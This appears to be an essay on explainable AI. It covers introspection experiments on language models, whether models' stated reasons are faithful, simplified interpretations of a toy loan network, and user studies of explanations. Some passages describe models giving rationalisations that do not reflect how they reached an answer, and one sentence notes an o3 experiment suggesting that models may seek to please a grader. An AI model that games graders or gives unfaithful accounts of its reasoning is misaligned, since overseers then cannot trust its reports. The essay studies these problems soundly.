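But 5–15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle makes the first decision intelligible, as Dray required of a reason explanation, but it did not determine which option the model chose.

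Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged access to themselves, but the outside models in their comparison may have known too little about how the first model usually behaves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, removed this difference in knowledge. They first gathered cases in which an edit to the prompt did or did not change what a model wrote. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

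They then trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the effects of such edits. Each learned from data about itself and, separately, from the same kind of data about the other. Both got better at the task, but neither predicted its own behaviour any better than the other model did. So at least for these two, an outside observer could acquire the apparent self-knowledge. Stronger models may differ, and nobody has run this comparison on those that Mayne and colleagues tested.

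### Reporting an implanted thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for self-knowledge more directly by adding patterns to the activations of several Claude models and asking whether they noticed anything. To get a pattern for "all caps", for example, he recorded the activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted those for an ordinary text. He told the models beforehand that he might inject a thought, and did so in only some of the trials.

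In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It said this before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer. With the best choice of layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The control trials matter just as much, because a model that always claimed to notice something would seem to detect every injection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

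Lindsey counts a model's report of its internal state as introspection only if the report is accurate, depends on that state, and is not inferred from the model's own earlier words. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just say the injected word. Lindsey had only indirect evidence that models met this last condition, and he warns that they may have made up the colourful details in their reports.

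Later studies narrow down what the models detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment on two open models and found no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials. The models often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently guessing apples. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* adds that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input, so they may be detecting only that something is odd. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that the signal of an injection is present in the middle layers but fades in the last ones, so the 20% success rate may understate what the model detects.

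How well a model detects its own internal states also depends on what they represent. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model detected 242 of 500 concepts at least 32% of the time and the rest less often. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a model that had not been trained to name states representing pain reported them hardly more often than in matched control trials, by at most 2.2 percentage points. Yet these states changed its behaviour, and it could be trained to name them without error.

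One of Lindsey's experiments comes close to asking a model why it said something. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before that point, it accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state and not only on the text. Such a report can still be wrong, since the model said it had intended a word that Lindsey had written.

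### Whether a good argument is enough

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* supports the view that people want reasons for an answer, not a trace of activations. It points out that humans can't report the activity of their neurons either, and nobody concludes that they can't explain themselves. Zerilli (2020), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that officials usually explain even high-stakes decisions in terms of beliefs and goals, so an explanation of that form is often enough for an automated decision too, as long as it tracks how the system behaves.

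That proviso is essential. Suppose that a model chooses a wrong answer in a chemistry test because of a hint and then gives a chemical argument for it. If we show the model that the argument's main premise is false and it keeps its answer, the argument was a bad justification of the answer, not an explanation of it. A model can also make a good choice and explain it wrongly. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) found that language models often chose settings that made programs run faster but misidentified why the settings worked. He concludes that an explanation has to be connected to the action by a basing relation. That relation was missing when Marco guessed the right probability from an applicant's nervous look.

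*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that reason explanations don't suit opaque models, because they presuppose a decision-maker with recognisable beliefs and concerns. For an interpretationist, whether a model is such a decision-maker depends on how well attributing such beliefs to it explains its behaviour, so the objection can't rule out reason explanations for every system in advance.

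A model's explanation can sometimes be useful even if it doesn't faithfully report how the model reached its output. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. If she can check the evidence herself, she doesn't need to know why the model mentioned it. But she does need a faithful explanation if she relies on the model's verdict or wants to know when it would change. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

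Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, imagine a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain need to see a heart specialist the same day. A simple rule gives 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a protein that signals heart damage) and half a point for age over 65, and subtracts 1 if there is a clear cause unrelated to the heart. The clinic refers anyone with at least 2 points. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, and a raised troponin level would bring the total to 2.5, enough for a referral. When a doctor asks a chatbot what would change its recommendation, it replies that this depends on the overall picture, an answer that is hard to fault because it rules out almost nothing.

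A definite reason is easier to test. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tests such reasons by adding the information whose absence the model gave as its reason. Llama-3.1-8B was asked to choose the film whose director died later, and its stated reason for rejecting one film was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length had no effect, and neither did adding the information about the death to the profile of a film that the model hadn't mentioned.

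In one group of three models, cases in which only the relevant sentence changed the choice were 3.57 times as common as cases in which only the irrelevant one did, but Rastogi found no reliable difference in a second group of three. With six options instead of four, even an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when it was in the profile of the film the model had named than when it was in the profile of a film the model had not named. The models may therefore have identified the runner-up more reliably than the reason it lost.

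## Choosing an explanation and judging whether it is good

An explanation can be true and still be useless to the person who asked for it. Suppose the bank sends the refused applicant a letter containing the loan network's formulas, with the income, debt and hidden values filled in. The derivation of the refusal is correct, but an applicant who can't follow it still won't understand why the loan was refused. We could say that the applicant has an explanation but doesn't understand it, or that a text hasn't explained anything if its reader can't understand it.

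### Explanation and understanding

Erasmus and colleagues choose the first description. They note that most philosophers of understanding agree that having an explanation of something is necessary but not sufficient for understanding it. We must also grasp the explanation, and whether we do depends partly on us, so a reader's failure to understand does not prove that the explanation is missing.

Pragmatic accounts of explanation give the audience a larger role. For van Fraassen, the questioner's interests determine which considerations count as an answer. Peter Achinstein analysed explaining as a speech act that a speaker performs to make something understandable to someone. Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon only if they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, meaning that they can see the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation.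 Someone who understands the loan network in this sense sees at once that a small pay rise won't help an applicant who would still owe more than they earn. De Regt adds that standards of intelligibility change. Seventeenth-century physicists found only pushes and collisions intelligible, but after Newton's success, later physicists accepted gravity acting at a distance.

The audience affects whether an explanation is useful, but that doesn't mean it affects whether the explanation is correct. Once the applicant has specified which refusal they are asking about, and which alternative they are comparing it with, the same answers are true whoever reads them. Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, report that the philosopher Juan Durán makes a similar point, arguing that much of XAI confuses the structure of an explanation with the practice of giving one.

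Páez thinks that nobody can state a true explanation of an opaque network's output, and that XAI should aim at understanding instead. He borrows De Regt's example of a student who knows that carbon dioxide causes global warming but doesn't understand why the planet is warming until she can connect the gas to the greenhouse effect. Someone who understands a system can say what would happen if things were different, and may also be able to repair it, improve it or game it. Páez thinks XAI should test for understanding by testing such abilities, which researchers can do without guessing what a person is thinking.

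This test is an advantage of Páez's view, and it doesn't depend on his claim about true explanations. But people can succeed at one task and fail at another using the same model. Durán compares typical XAI methods to Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun and planets circle the Earth. Ptolemy's followers could predict where Venus would appear in the sky, but their model could not account for the full set of phases that Galileo saw. Whether they understood the motion of Venus depends on which of these two tasks we use as the test.

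### Turning one explanation into another

Erasmus and colleagues keep explanation as the goal and rely on interpretation to make it easier to understand. They classify interpretations in three ways.

A partial interpretation keeps the same explanandum. For example, we can explain the same refusal with the wider rule about debts of 3 or more instead of the derivation from the weights. We can also keep the premises and shorten only the reasoning, as when a mathematician finds a simpler proof. A total interpretation changes every part, including the explanandum. For example, a log might record that the output was class 0 because unit 1 was at 0 and unit 2 was at 2. An engineer who knows what these labels stand for can rewrite this as "The network refused the loan because the income did not exceed the debt, and the debt was 2 units over the limit."

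The second distinction is between global and local interpretations. A local interpretation explains only some of the cases the original covered. Erasmus and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to output the absolute value of any number, so 3 and −3 both give 3. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can use the simpler law that the output equals the input. In the loan network, we can drop h1 for everyone who earns no more than they owe, which makes their score 1 − 3·h2. This formula is exact within that range but false outside it, so the explanation has to include the range.

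Finally, an interpretation can be exact or approximate. The loan network's decisions have an exact interpretation that doesn't mention hidden units:

- Approve if the debt is below 2⅓, or if the income is above 2.5 times the debt minus 3.5.

A rougher rule is easier to remember:

- Approve if the debt is at most 2, or if the income is at least 6.

The rough rule agrees with the network on 30 (about 94%) of the 32 applicants whose incomes are whole numbers from 1 to 8 and whose debts are whole numbers from 1 to 4.

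Engineers often train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate a large network. A tree can imitate the network as closely as we like, but Erasmus and colleagues point out that close imitations of useful networks tend to be very large, which makes them harder to understand. Even an exact interpretation may not help everyone, just as a person who understands an English sentence may not understand its translation.

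### Whether a simplification has to be false

Rudin argues that a substitute model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. Where the two differ, the substitute misdescribes what the original does. An exact match is possible, since the exact rule for the loan network gets every decision right and is easier to follow than the formulas. But Rudin could fairly ask why the bank doesn't replace the network with the rule. For high-stakes decisions, she advised using interpretable models from the start.

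Her argument applies only to substitutes for the whole model. The rule about debts of 3 or more is simpler than the network but still entirely true, because it doesn't cover anyone else.

Nobody has a short, exact rule for most large networks, so it matters whether a false rule can still help people understand them. Páez thinks it can if it is "true enough", in the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase. An engineer can understand why a bridge collapsed by using Newton's mechanics, which is strictly false but very accurate for bridges. Will Fleisher likewise argues that scientists accept highly idealised models that capture causal patterns, and that there is no reason in principle to treat a method like LIME differently.

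Whether the rough rule is good enough depends on its use. It approves 22 of the 32 applicants, the same number as the network, because its two errors cancel out. A manager estimating how many loans the bank will make could therefore rely on it. But it would mislead the refused applicant who owes 4, because it treats an income of 6 as enough, whereas the network gives that application a score of −1 and refuses it. We can't tell from the 94% figure whether the errors lie close to the case someone is asking about. Pafla and colleagues warn that people may also mistake features of the substitute for features of the model. The rough rule, for example, has a threshold at an income of 6 that the network lacks.

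Knoks and Raleigh side with the optimists about idealisation but see an unsolved problem. Physicists who ignore friction know that they are ignoring it and roughly when it matters. We don't know how a large network gets from input to output, so we can't tell what a simple substitute leaves out or when the omission will matter. We can partly remedy this by running the network on as many new inputs as we like, which engineers can't do with a bridge. But nobody can try every input, and a substitute that passed a million tests could still fail on an unusual application.

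Páez's example of a successful substitute supports Rudin's position more than his. In 2015 Benjamin Letham, Rudin and colleagues built short lists of if-then rules to predict strokes. The lists did about as well as one kind of complex model and not much worse than two others. The team derived them from patient data, not from another model's outputs, so a doctor who uses such a list doesn't have to worry about a hidden model behind it. Where a simple model performs this well, Rudin's advice seems right. But nobody has a list of rules that can do the work of a chatbot, so we have to simplify to explain one.

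### Brief explanations and the standard for machines

Zerilli defends simplified explanations for people who want to judge whether a decision was justified. Such an explanation can omit most of the system's workings, and even idealise them, if it is intelligible and lets us predict what the system will do. When a council bans tall buildings, we ask which two or three considerations persuaded the majority, not what happened in the councillors' brains. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a network told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation that the network treats snow as a sign of a wolf leaves out nearly everything else about it, but is enough to show that the classification was unjustified.

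Unlike good stories, these explanations must support predictions, so we can check whether the factors they cite would produce the same decision again. Zerilli sets the standard at the accuracy of the explanations that human officials give, while conceding that it may be impossible to measure. An explanation can also predict correctly while citing a factor the system never used. A tool that estimates the risk of reoffending may never receive a prisoner's race, yet race may predict its scores because it correlates with criminal history. Zerilli calls an explanation that cites race somewhat misleading but still valuable. It seems better to say that it correctly describes a pattern across the scores but is false as an explanation of any individual score.

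Zerilli admits that we sometimes need a deeper explanation, for example to repair a malfunction. We may also need one when a correlation makes no sense by itself. For example, a system might find that pneumonia patients with asthma recover more often than others. This is probably because doctors treat them more aggressively, so a hospital that took asthma as a sign of low risk could harm them. To avoid this mistake, the hospital has to know about the patients' treatment as well as the system's reasoning.

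He mainly argues that machines in human jobs should, to begin with, meet the same standards as people. Brains are as hard to read as neural networks, so accepting a parole officer's stated reasons while demanding to see a network's inner workings would be a double standard. He thinks machines even have an advantage, because a network trained to score risk has no ulterior motives, while a parole officer may secretly be a prisoner's friend. That is fair for the scoring tools he discusses, but the o3 experiment suggests that current language models can have motives of their own, such as pleasing a grader.

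There are also good reasons to expect more of machines. A bank can use the same network in every branch, so one fault may affect every applicant, whereas a loan officer's prejudices affect only the people she deals with. Machines are also easier to test. An engineer can rerun a refused application a thousand times with one figure changed, but a loan officer shown a second version would remember the first. These are reasons to ask for evidence that is easy to get from a machine and impossible to get from a person, but they don't justify rejecting an explanation just because it is brief.

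Durán and Karin Jongsma would ask for less explanation and more evidence of reliability. They think doctors can be justified in believing a system's outputs if tests, past performance and expert knowledge show that a reliable process produced them. Knoks and Raleigh agree that a good record is sometimes enough, for instance when a network processes only standardised scans of one organ and new scans are unlikely to differ much from old ones. Such a record helps a doctor decide whether to believe a result, but it doesn't give a refused applicant anything to correct or dispute.

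### What explanations do for people

If people show understanding through what they can do, experiments should be able to test whether explanations produce it. Experiments can measure whether people get better at predicting a model or spotting its errors, or only trust it more, and the results differ considerably.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate the true prices of houses and showed them an AI model's price for each one. One group got no explanation of the model's price, and another got a score for the importance of each feature. A third saw one altered version of the house that would have led to a different prediction, and a fourth saw ranges of values that would have done so. Only the group that saw ranges estimated the true prices significantly better than the group without explanations. When participants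 then had to predict the model's prices for other houses, none of the explanations made a significant difference.

The second result is the better test of whether they understood the model, because the first shows that ranges helped people use a price they could already see. In a final round, those who had seen ranges also let the AI decide more often, which was mostly sensible because its errors were smaller than theirs. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

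Earlier experiments had similar results. Páez cites work from 2020 in which maps of the important pixels barely helped people predict a network's output for new images. In a 2021 study by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues, rules helped people identify the factor that decided a case but did not help them predict the system's advice in new cases, and counterfactual examples helped with neither task.

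For errors, the most informative experiment is by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave 125 high-school graduates hard exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, of which four were wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. There were five groups of 25:

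| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the model's reasoning judged just as well overall, and they accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the drop in acceptance from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance. The one-sided arguments look worst because they made people more willing to accept both right and wrong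 answers.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. However, a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments afterwards, so the arguments could not be a record of how R1 reached its answers. Participants evidently based their ratings on how clear the text was rather than on where it came from.

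*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) found a similar gap between what people like and what helps them. Its 50 participants read GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with a single error planted in some of the texts. They preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but found errors more easily in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led them to mistakenly report errors in correct reasoning more often, and to trust the reasoning highly with little willingness to check it.

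Trust is the easiest effect for an explanation to produce. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text by a language model to visual explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26. People whose sense of understanding rose more also gained more trust, but these ratings don't measure whether they actually understood. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that participants' average trust was 7.3 in a system that scored sleep recordings without explanations, 8.4 in their own scoring, and 8.8 in a system with explanations. At least one participant trusted the explanations but performed poorly. According to *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people relied on an AI system too much partly because their understanding and trust had increased.

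The effects also vary with the task. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites two experiments. In one, on predicting share prices, explanations helped people estimate whether a classifier was right. In the other, on images, implausible explanations made people underestimate a classifier's accuracy. Anyone who offers an explanation should therefore test it with the people and the task it is meant for, but Röber and colleagues cite a finding that only 7% of papers proposing methods for counterfactual explanations tested them with users.

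### One refusal, four questioners

The loan network refused an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 4. Four people ask why, and each needs a different explanation.

The applicant wants to know what would have led to an approval. A counterfactual explanation with ranges fits best: "At your income, the network would have approved any debt below 2.6. At your debt, it would have approved any income above 6.5." The applicant can test this by submitting the same income with a debt of 2.5. If the network rejects that application, the explanation is false. For a large network, nobody could derive such ranges from the formulas, so the bank would have to run many altered applications and should tell the applicant which ones it tried. The explanation doesn't mention the hidden units or why the bank counts debt so heavily, and it doesn't guarantee that the bank will still use this network next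 year.

An auditor who wants to know whether the bank treats groups of people fairly can start with the exact rule for all decisions and figures on who applies, because one refusal can't show this. Suppose everyone in two groups earns 4, but members of the first group owe 2 and members of the second owe 3. The network approves everyone in the first group with a score of 5 and refuses everyone in the second with a score of 0, although it receives no information about groups. If the auditor finds two applicants with the same income and debt but different decisions, the rule can't be the whole explanation, and perhaps an employee is overruling the network. Even a correct rule won't explain why one group owes more or settle whether the difference in approvals is unfair.

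An engineer checking the program needs to know the mechanism. The unit for surplus income was at 0, the unit for debt above 2 was at 2, and the final sum combined these into a score of −5. Setting the debt unit to 0 should raise the score to 1. If the score stays at −5, the program doesn't work as described, and the engineer may have to look for a fault in the code or the memory. This explanation would be equally good if the lending policy were outrageous, because it doesn't cover whether a debt of 4 is a sensible ground for refusing a loan.

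A judge has to decide whether the refusal was justified. The network has no reasons of its own, but the people who chose it do. The bank might explain that it penalises debts above 2 because past customers with such debts often defaulted. This is a reason explanation of the bank's conduct, and the judge needs evidence both that the penalty made a difference to this applicant, which the engineer's test can show, and that the managers adopted the penalty for the reason they now give. If their records show that they first looked at the default figures after the applicant complained, the explanation is false, even if the figures are accurate and would have been a good reason. If the explanation is true, the judge still has to decide whether the law allows a bank to refuse a loan for that reason.
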